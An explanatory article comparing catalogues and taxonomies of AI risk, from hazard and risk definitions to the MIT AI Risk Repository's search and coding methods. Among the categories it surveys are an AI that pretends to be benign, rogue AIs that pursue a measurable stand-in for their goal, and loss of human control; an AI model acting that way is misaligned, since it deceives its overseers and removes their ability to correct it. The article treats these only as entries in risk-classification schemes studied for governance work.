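# Catalogues of AI risk and the specification of causal pathways to harm

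## Hazard, harm, risk and causal pathway: the basic concepts

A catalogue of AI risks is an organised list of ways artificial intelligence could do damage. Universities, companies and governments compile such lists so that developers, auditors and lawmakers know what to look for. An entry usually names something that could go wrong and places it under a heading, but it seldom includes a causal pathway, which is the series of steps by which some feature of an AI system leads to somebody's injury or loss.

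Overreliance in the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of more than 1,700 risks, is a good example. On the repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the category "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who become emotionally or materially dependent on AI systems because they trust or rely on them. The same short description also includes manipulators who exploit that trust, inappropriate use in a medical emergency, and weaker social ties. The individual entries are narrower. One from 2024, reproduced in the third-party copy PromptRiskDB, concerns people who ask an AI for medical, legal or financial advice and trust an inaccurate answer. Another, from IBM and also in PromptRiskDB, describes a person who accepts a model's output when it is probably wrong. Both are tagged as human-caused,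 unintentional and arising after deployment.

A reader cannot tell from this which system gave the advice, and a general chatbot will fail in different ways and at different rates from a hospital's triage tool. The user might be a tired parent or a nurse with a reference book. "Inaccurate" could mean an invented dose, an obsolete guideline or a missing warning. A pharmacist may or may not be there to catch the mistake, and the harm could be an hour's worry or a death. These gaps matter because different problems need different remedies. Better training data can help with obsolete guidelines, for example, but not with the lack of a pharmacist to check the advice.

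Here is one way to fill them, using an invented case. A parent asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a medicine to give a feverish child, and the chatbot answers with the adult dose. The parent gives that dose without checking the leaflet in the box, and the child falls seriously ill. Each step is now a claim that somebody could check. For example, a tester can ask the chatbot a thousand dosing questions, and a researcher can count how many parents read the leaflet.

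### Hazard, event, harm and risk

Safety engineers have names for the parts of such a story. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In AI it may be a capability, tendency or defect of the system, and here it is the chatbot's tendency to confuse adult and child doses. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and the most important one here is the parent giving the medicine. Harm is the damage that results when the hazard takes effect. The EU's AI Act does not define harm as such, but the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition would cover the child's sickness but not the hour's worry.

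In *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu define overreliance as users accepting incorrect AI outputs, and they point out that calls for human oversight make those users the last line of defence. On that reading, the incorrect output is the hazard and overreliance is the failure of a safeguard. The catalogue entry therefore records a middle step in the pathway but omits both the hazard and the resulting harm.

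Writers define "hazard" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining a hazard as an inherent property, condition or state, such as high voltage. It reserves the wider term "risk source" for things that are not harmful in themselves but still give rise to risk, such as poor data or confusion about who has authority to decide. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats hazards and threats as two types of risk source. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity.

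The terminology is most inconsistent for a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls this ability a hazard but admits that the line between hazards and other risk sources is partly subjective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat it as a hazardous event. The MIT AI Risk Repository places it in a category of risks, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". None of these choices is a serious problem by itself, but hazard counts from different documents are not comparable.

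Risk has a more settled meaning in safety work: the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51, a standard behind many product-safety rules, both define it this way. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) considers the broader definition less relevant to advanced AI, because many of the people at risk are outside the developer's organisation. It also draws on an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in which risk has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is part of the risk because a likelihood has to be the likelihood of something.

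To calculate the expected harm from a given scenario, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three terms: how often the triggering event occurs, the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, and the size of the resulting harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 10,000 parents a year the wrong dose for their child, that 2 per cent of them administer it without checking, and that one in twenty of the children who receive it is admitted to hospital. The expected harm is ten admissions a year. If four of those would have happened anyway, because the parents would have found a wrong dose through a web search, the chatbot's uplift, or the harm it adds to what would have happened without it, is six admissions a year.

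### Why a capability is not yet a risk

A capability is something a system can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. AI companies test for capabilities before release, and their safety frameworks mostly prescribe precautions once a model passes some level of capability. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves: a test score is an input to a calculation of risk, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. A formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues discuss, makes the objection concrete:

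P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

A test can settle the first factor. Even if that factor is 1, the product may lie anywhere between zero and one, because the other two factors depend on who wants to do harm, whom they would target and what obstacles they face. Aviation rules, by contrast, limit risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that the American rule limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. A pass mark on a virology test is not in such units, and converting it into them requires a pathway.

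Capability thresholds still have some merit. Developers can measure capabilities before anybody is hurt, and where a misuse pathway depends on a capability, the absence of that capability closes the pathway regardless of the other two factors. But thresholds only address harm that comes from competence. Chin separates risks in which a model succeeds at something unwanted from risks in which it fails at something wanted, and the wrong dose is a failure. A chatbot could stay below every dangerous-capability threshold and still put children in hospital. Improving the chatbot might help less than expected, since parents may stop reading the leaflet once the chatbot is nearly always right. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "automation bias" for relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny of their output.

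### Four kinds of document

Four terms for the documents in this field are easy to run together. In what follows they have these meanings:

| Term | What it is | Overreliance on medical advice, in each |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Any organised list of AI risks | A line that names overreliance |
| Taxonomy | A catalogue with categories that follow a stated principle | The same line, under "Human-Computer Interaction" |
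| Threat model | A causal pathway precise enough to examine step by step, with or without a malicious actor | The steps from the parent's question to the sick child |
| Risk model | A threat model with estimates of likelihood and size | The same steps, with 10,000 wrong doses, 2 per cent and one in twenty |

The MIT repository contains a database and two taxonomies. One of these, the "Causal Taxonomy", sorts risks by who or what caused them, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment. These categories are useful for filtering the database, but the name "Causal Taxonomy" could mislead. The categories describe a cause without giving the sequence of steps from it to harm, and two risks with identical tags can have nothing else in common.

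Turning a threat model into a risk model requires numbers, and most AI harms have little history from which to take them. Modellers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. They also look for indicators, which are observable quantities, such as a test score or an incident count, used to judge a single step in the pathway. Touzet and colleagues want each scenario to come with an estimate, because risks are hard to compare from scenarios alone and estimates by themselves give an incomplete picture. That seems right for deciding whether to release a model, but it undervalues threat models without numbers. These can still show where a safeguard would have to go, a benefit that Murray and colleagues also claim for models before quantification.

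### Threat modelling and risk modelling

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which independent experts drafted under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, has developers carry out "systemic risk modelling". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, defines this as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. Many people call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that phrase because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

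That meaning centres on an attacker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the established cybersecurity methods as ways of breaking an attacker's behaviour into steps that can be observed and assessed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) likewise places threats mainly within security, where the concern is that a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability will be compromised. Chin concludes that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not have. The Code's glossary does not spell this out.

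The objection has merit. Misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, involves a human attacker, but misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, does not. The case of the parent with the feverish child involves no adversary at all, so an analysis that started by identifying one would produce nothing. But the MIT category also includes people who exploit a user's trust, so one heading can need both kinds of analysis.

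Sources still differ on what "threat modelling" and "risk modelling" mean. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it more broadly, to include any way a system could "otherwise cause harm", and the table above uses "threat model" in the same broad sense. The Code also separates risk modelling from estimating probability and severity, so a developer could complete the Code's "risk modelling" and have only what the table calls a threat model.

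### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, but there is no agreed threshold. Chin gives as examples several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The threshold in aviation is much lower. Murray and colleagues, explaining the American rule on flight safety, use "catastrophic event" for a failure that would prevent a single aircraft from flying on and landing safely. An airliner carries a few hundred people, so the death tolls implied by the two usages differ by a factor of thousands. A cyberattack that killed three hundred hospital patients would be catastrophic by the aviation standard but probably not by Chin's. Two lists of catastrophic risks may therefore differ only because their compilers used different thresholds.

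An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Chin counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Extinction would meet any threshold for catastrophe, but a permanent loss of potential might not, because it need not kill anyone. It would not meet a threshold based only on deaths, and it fits Chin's definition only through the clause about disruption to the global order.

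"Systemic risk" is the most likely of the three to mislead, because two of its common meanings are nearly mutually exclusive. In ordinary use it is a risk to a whole society or economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links it to changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures, and distinguishes it from risks that come directly from AI capabilities. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

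The Code names four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop AI systems). A society that slowly forgot how to make medical decisions without chatbots would face a systemic risk in the ordinary sense. Whether that risk also met the legal definition would depend on whether only the most advanced models could cause it.

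Whichever threshold a compiler picks, users of the list need to ask whether anything important is missing. A list can be judged complete only against a stated standard, and its length is poor evidence of completeness. Jackson and colleagues note that many of the MIT entries overlap, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking.

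The other question is whether anyone can describe, for each entry, a mechanism that evidence can test. Doing so for the wrong dose took a few sentences, most of which a poison-control centre could check. It is much harder for the gravest entries. Chin complains that writers mostly discuss human extinction from AI in vague terms, without describing the steps that would lead to it from present systems. There is also no past case to copy those steps from.

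## How risk taxonomies divide the field

Some taxonomies sort AI risks by how a danger arises, some by the kind of damage it does, and some by who should answer for it. Chin surveyed overviews of catastrophic and existential risk from AI and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". The choice of categories still matters, because people easily overlook a risk that has no category, and a badly chosen category can lead them to the wrong remedy.

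The schemes can be compared by whether their categories are mutually exclusive, meaning that no case belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, meaning that every case belongs to at least one. Sorting hospital patients into those under 18 and those 18 or over meets both conditions. Sorting them into children, women and smokers meets neither, because a woman who smokes fits two categories and a man who does not smoke fits none.

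### Sorting by cause

One of the earliest schemes concerns how an AI system becomes dangerous in the first place. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, crossed two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes. Three of the causes are external: somebody's deliberate act, a mistake, and the system's surroundings. The fourth is internal and covers systems that modify themselves. This gives eight cells, labelled a to h, each shown here with some of Yampolskiy's examples:

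| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | a: a military robot; sabotage by an insider | c: a bug; goals at odds with human values | e: a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | g: a system that improves itself and acquires its own goals |
| After deployment | b: hackers alter a safe system | d: an undetected bug; a misheard command | f: a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | h: a superhuman system that pretends to be benign; a group of AIs that are safe only individually |

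The cells in Yampolskiy's taxonomy give causes, not the steps from cause to harm, despite the word "pathways" in the title. The cells also overlap, and Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems would fit several of them. He puts each problem where it is most likely to occur. The proportions look odd today, since the column with signals from space and cosmic rays has as many cells as the column with programming errors and misaligned goals. Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the gravest danger, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault.

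Later researchers kept the layout but changed the contents. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) has a matrix with the same two stages but only two causes, malicious people and unintended failures. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper behind the MIT database, bases its Causal Taxonomy on Yampolskiy's scheme, partly because that scheme was simple and widely cited. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly credits Yampolskiy with the MIT version's three axes (entity, intentionality and timing).

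Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also sort by cause, but they consider only catastrophes. They name four sources and match each to a type of cause:

- Malicious use is an intentional cause. Terrorists might use AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- An AI race is an environmental or structural cause. Competing companies or armies might hand decisions to AI systems too early.
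- Organisational risks are accidental causes, such as poor safety practices at a developer.
- Rogue AIs are an internal cause. A system might learn to satisfy a measurable stand-in for its goal instead of the goal itself, or its goals might drift over time.

These four sources are nearly the same as Yampolskiy's four causes, without the two stages. The main change is that "environment" now means competition rather than cosmic rays. One source can also lead to another. A company in a race may spend less on security as a result, one of its models may then leak, and a criminal may use the leaked model. Three of the four sources contribute to that event, so these categories are not mutually exclusive either.

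### Sorting by harm

A list of causes does not identify who is harmed. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, focused more on the harm itself. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) sorts 21 risks from language models, the systems behind chatbots, into six areas. The table below uses the paper's names for the areas. The individual risks, slightly shortened, come from an earlier, longer version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021).

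| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and social groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information; material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts |
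| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use when a system seems human; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation; stereotypes that a system's implied gender or ethnicity promotes |
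| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental costs of operation; more inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to the benefits |

The areas follow different principles. Misinformation is a kind of damage, or close to one, while "malicious uses" describes an intention and "human-computer interaction" describes a setting, so one case can belong to several areas. When a chatbot gives a parent the adult dose for a feverish child, the bad medical information is a misinformation harm, and the parent's unchecked trust is an interaction harm.

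Weidinger and colleagues collected the risks in workshops at DeepMind and then searched the literature for gaps. They separated observed risks from anticipated ones. They left out harms from training the models, most harms that depend on a specific application, and models that combine language with vision or robotics. The longer version also excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away. They finished it in summer 2021 and expected to have missed risks that only time would reveal.

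Others soon reused the areas. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of questions for testing chatbots' safeguards, keeps the first five and drops the sixth, which seems sensible because no single chatbot answer puts someone out of work. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) numbers the individual risks so that assessors can cite them when documenting a system. The MIT compilers built their second taxonomy from the same six areas and, as Rao and colleagues note, added a seventh for failures and limitations of the AI system itself.

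*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers harm on a larger scale. It cites the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but in practice includes large-scale threats to society in general. The researchers found 1,781 documents in three academic databases and kept 86 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They drew 13 categories of risk from these. Six are things AI could damage: democracy, fundamental rights, the economy, the environment, information and non-humans. The other seven are warfare, security, power, governance, discrimination, irreversible change and control. The researchers also listed 50 sources of risk, from biased training data to competition between countries.

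A documented search has an advantage over a workshop because other people can repeat it and see what it might have missed. But it can find only what academics had already written in English under the chosen search terms. Uuk and colleagues call the result a first version from a rapid review, and they take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. Some boundaries are also unclear. The scheme places arms races under security but the weapons themselves under warfare, and "governance", which covers failures of oversight, looks more like a cause than an effect. The scheme is still in use, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reproduces all 13 categories.

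### Sorting by accountability

Nobody can tell from any of these lists whether something is missing. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a scheme that would leave no gaps. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrowed the idea of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to divide up every way a system could fail. Their tree starts from the condition that AI technology has led to harm on the scale of a society. Five yes-or-no questions about the creators of the technology follow:

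1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
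5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Let Q1 to Q5 stand for a "yes" to each question. Then the types are:

- Type 1 = not Q1
- Type 2 = Q1 and not Q2
- Type 3 = Q1, Q2 and not Q3
- Type 4 = Q1, Q2, Q3 and not Q4
- Type 5 = Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 and not Q5
- Type 6 = Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 and Q5

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so every case leaves the tree at exactly one point. The types are therefore exhaustive and mutually exclusive. This follows from the form of the questions alone, so it holds even for cases that nobody has imagined yet. A list gathered from examples has no such guarantee, since the next case may resemble none of them. Adding an "other" category would cover such a case without describing it.

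Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can easily be exhaustive without being useful. Their example is sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every case.

Critch and Russell give up detail to guarantee that their taxonomy covers every case. Their tree sorts the 32 possible combinations of answers to five yes-or-no questions into six types, and all 16 combinations that begin with "no" fall into Type 1. One example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes. Another is a fictional story in which employers and police rely on the same predictions about who will be arrested, and so trap innocent people in unemployment and crime. In a third, automated companies trade among themselves until they have used up resources that people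 need to live. These examples have different victims and mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out, so it works much like an "other" category.

The guarantee also requires definite answers, but it is unclear whether a company "expected" a "substantial" risk if two of its engineers expected one and its managers did not. The tree leaves out harm that does not affect a whole society.

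### Two cases under the five schemes

Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's matrix for assuming that an AI system's creators share a single intention, when several systems with different creators may be involved. For example, several banks might use AI agents to trade shares. If one agent sells and the price falls, the others might sell in response, and the market could crash within minutes even though every agent worked as designed.

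In a second invented case, a company uses an AI coding assistant to write the software for its customer accounts. The code has a security flaw, which the company's reviewer misses. A criminal finds the flaw and steals customers' records without using any AI.

| Scheme | Trading crash | Flaw in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Cell h or cell f | Cell c or d for the flaw; no place for the thief |
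| Weidinger and colleagues | No place | No clear place |
| Critch and Russell | Type 1 | Type 3 or 4, if the harm is large enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, at most | Organisational risk, at most |
| Uuk and colleagues | Economy | Security or fundamental rights, if the harm is large enough |

Yampolskiy anticipated something like the crash, since cell h includes groups of AIs that are safe individually but dangerous together. But that column is for systems that modify themselves, which the trading agents do not do. Cell f, which covers dangers from a system's surroundings, fits at least as well, because each agent's surroundings include the other agents. Weidinger and colleagues have no entry for a market crash. In Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, the nearest source is an AI race, but that source applies only if the banks adopted the agents under competitive pressure. Uuk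 and colleagues are the most informative, because their economy category includes financial instability. Their sources also include AI trading, high-speed operation, interconnected networks, and harm that interacting components cause together and nobody can trace to one of them.

The theft is harder to place because it combines a mistake with a crime, and most of the schemes cover only one of these. *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, a summary of the work by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines malicious use as people intentionally using AIs to cause harm, which the thief did not do. Uuk and colleagues can classify the damage, but none of their 50 sources is about defective code.

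The theft of one company's records would not meet Critch and Russell's starting condition, but the same flaw in thousands of companies might. The harm would then be Type 3 if the assistant's developer expected no substantial risk, and Type 4 if it knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Type 5 seems to cover criminal misuse, since Critch and Russell include a delivery drone that somebody converts to carry explosives. But the questions in their tree concern the creators' intentions, and the makers of a delivery drone intend no harm. The example therefore conflicts with the tree, so even a scheme with exclusive categories can leave room for dispute.

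Such disputes are common when categories overlap. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the entries in the MIT repository into its seven domains, and the model matched the human coders 83 per cent of the time. They concluded that many mismatches were not necessarily errors, because the entries fitted more than one domain. For example, one entry concerned an ideal system that somebody uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model filed it under malicious use and the human coders under failures and limitations of AI systems. A compiler can avoid such choices by describing each risk along several dimensions, as Chin does with seven.

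### What each principle is good for

Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Their own scheme does best at assigning responsibility. In the trading case, it implies that no single bank can solve the problem, so somebody has to oversee how the agents interact. For Type 4, they recommend outside audits, since a company that profits from a harmful product has little reason to investigate it. For Type 2, they suggest systems that take account of their own popularity, since a chatbot can harmlessly send one person to Central Park for lunch, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park.

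Sorting by harm is better for identifying victims. "Worse performance for some languages", for example, affects the more than 80 million speakers of Javanese. Weidinger and colleagues report that nobody had systematically created labelled training data in that language. Their longer version also traces harms to their origins, which helps in choosing safeguards. If a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, developers can remove the data. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that the origin is an imperfect guide, since restricting access to the model may help too. A safeguard against one harm can also worsen another. Tools that filter toxic language, for example, wrongly flag a disproportionate amount of what marginalised groups write.

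Classifying risks by cause and timing is most useful for deciding when to act. Testing before release might catch the coding assistant's tendency to write insecure code, but it cannot stop someone from hacking the assistant a year later. The four sources of catastrophe suit decisions by governments and company boards. Irigoyen and colleagues list the remedies Hendrycks and colleagues propose, including biosecurity, strict access controls, a better safety culture and international coordination. Uuk and colleagues' categories would help a government decide which ministries to involve, but they are less helpful for choosing safeguards, because one effect on society can have many causes.

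### How ethics and safety researchers categorise risk

The choice of principle also depends on a researcher's field. AI ethics mostly concerns fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use, while AI safety focuses more on whether systems are reliable and stay under human control. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They sorted the risks in the ethics papers into Weidinger and colleagues' six areas and 60 narrower categories.

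For the safety papers, they used 56 narrower categories under headings that mostly describe technical failures, whereas the ethics headings tend to name harms. They count seven safety headings in the text but list eight in the table: noise and outliers, domain-specific risks, lack of monitoring, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, system misspecification, adversarial attacks, and conditions that change over time.

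This contrast comes partly from the method, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh adapted their main categories from earlier taxonomies and one of them assigned all the papers to categories from their titles and abstracts. But the papers' vocabulary also supports the contrast. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appear almost only in the ethics papers, and terms for backdoor attacks and unfamiliar inputs almost only in the safety papers.

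The two fields nevertheless share several problems, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both also study how systems behave on data unlike their training data. Safety researchers measure how much performance falls, and ethics researchers examine whether the system becomes less fair. A reader who searched under only one field's headings would miss the other field's work on the same problem.

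Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns. They class 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage. That definition seems too strong. The figure is better evidence that the fields are separate than that they are hostile, because any paper that scores low on both scales falls into this class, and an engineer writing about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss ethics research.

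Among the 163 papers that do more, the rarest theme, discussed in only six, is that the safety of individual systems does not guarantee their collective safety. The trading crash is an example of this problem. The safety categories include conflicts between agents' goals under a heading for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, but each trading agent pursued the goal its bank had given it.

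## The MIT AI Risk Repository and what it found

Dozens of schemes now divide AI risks in different ways, and they often use the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to keeping a model from leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Peter Slattery and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, responded by copying the schemes into one database. The March 2026 version of their paper, *The AI risk repository*, covers 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The schemes include Yampolskiy's matrix, Critch and Russell's tree, and the taxonomies by Weidinger, Hendrycks, Uuk and their respective colleagues.

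### Finding and copying the entries

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Their search terms combined words for AI, words such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and words such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Including traced references and expert suggestions, they had 17,288 documents. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped when the last 50 documents had included nothing relevant and some other conditions were met, which left 9,343 documents unscreened.

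Because of this shortcut, the team nearly missed an important paper. One condition for stopping was that four key papers had appeared, but the software had put one of them several thousand places down the queue. The team blamed a bug and switched to a second model, which produced the missing paper within two records. They then screened until another 50 records in a row were irrelevant, and rechecked some of their rejections. These precautions were sensible, but the unscreened records could still include a relevant document.

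The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from tracing references (both the works a document cites and the works that cite it) and 9 from expert recommendations. Since then, people have recommended another 122 documents, and the team has accepted 31. The database search supplied fewer than a third of the current 74 documents, and recommendations supplied more than half. Another group could repeat the search, but it would probably get different recommendations.

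The repository's inclusion rules also exclude documents that are not in English, that cover a single sector or place, or that cover only one category of risk. A detailed catalogue of how diagnostic software fails in hospitals would not qualify.

Five researchers copied the risks into a spreadsheet in their original wording, with names, descriptions and page numbers, so that anyone can check an entry against its source. They recorded both headings and the items under them, so "Privacy risks" can be one entry and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. The total of 1,725 counts entries in other people's lists, which can overlap, although the paper once calls the risks "distinct". For instance, Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy contributes entries from both its 2021 and 2022 versions.

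### Building the causal taxonomy

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort a sample of entries with an existing scheme, look for themes among the entries that do not fit, and change the categories. They repeat this with new samples until the categories stop changing. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the initial scheme affects how they see everything else.

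The repository's causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's matrix and went through three rounds of revision. The team first split his "cause" into two variables, one for whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system and one for intent. The coders found "cause" too broad, since it also seemed to include intent and timing. In practice they had been noting who acted, so "cause" became "actor" and then "entity". "Environment" had only meant that nobody acted, so they stopped treating it as a kind of intention. They also wanted a place for agents that are neither human nor AI, because one document mentioned aliens.

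The final version has three variables with three options each:

| Variable | What it records | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

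"Other" is for entries that are ambiguous or cover more than one option, such as a risk that arises from the interaction between a person and a system. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries using this taxonomy. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk. For example, one entry was just "Governance - Regulation". The two most common combinations are a human intentionally causing harm after deployment (18 per cent) and an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14 per cent).

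These percentages describe how writers present risks, and they are poor evidence about what causes harm. Two entries could describe the same wrong-dose accident and be classified differently. An entry about the chatbot's mistake would probably go under "AI", as 87 per cent of the entries on false or misleading information do. An entry about the parent's misplaced trust could well go under "human", the most common choice for overreliance. The paper nevertheless suggests that regulators might use training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. That would be a mistake in the wrong-dose case, where a better chatbot might protect the child more reliably than a course for parents.

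The timing figures should also be read with care. The compilers worry that the small share of entries set before deployment could lead people to overlook threats from development, but they accept that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study. It may also be possible to address a risk before the stage at which it appears. Some 61 per cent of the entries on unfair discrimination are set after deployment, although biased training data is a common source.

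### The seven domains

The domain taxonomy sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm. Besides adding a seventh domain to Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, the team had to find room for attacks on AI systems and for competition and weak governance. They put the attacks in a domain with privacy and the other two in the socioeconomic domain. The taxonomy now has 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
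|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
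| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

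The domains overlap, but each entry gets only the most relevant subdomain, and this rule affects some of the shares. For example, an entry about AI-generated disinformation could fit under misinformation or misuse. Because "disinformation" is named under misuse, the misinformation domain looks smaller than the topic is.

The starting scheme also affected how the team classified documents. One of the 74, by Coghlan and Parker, is about how AI could harm animals, including intentionally. The team assigned it only to the environmental harm subdomain, although cruelty to an animal has little in common with the things they use to define that subdomain, such as the energy use of data centres and the carbon footprint of hardware.

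### Growth since 2024

The repository has had four versions:

| Version | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | More than 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

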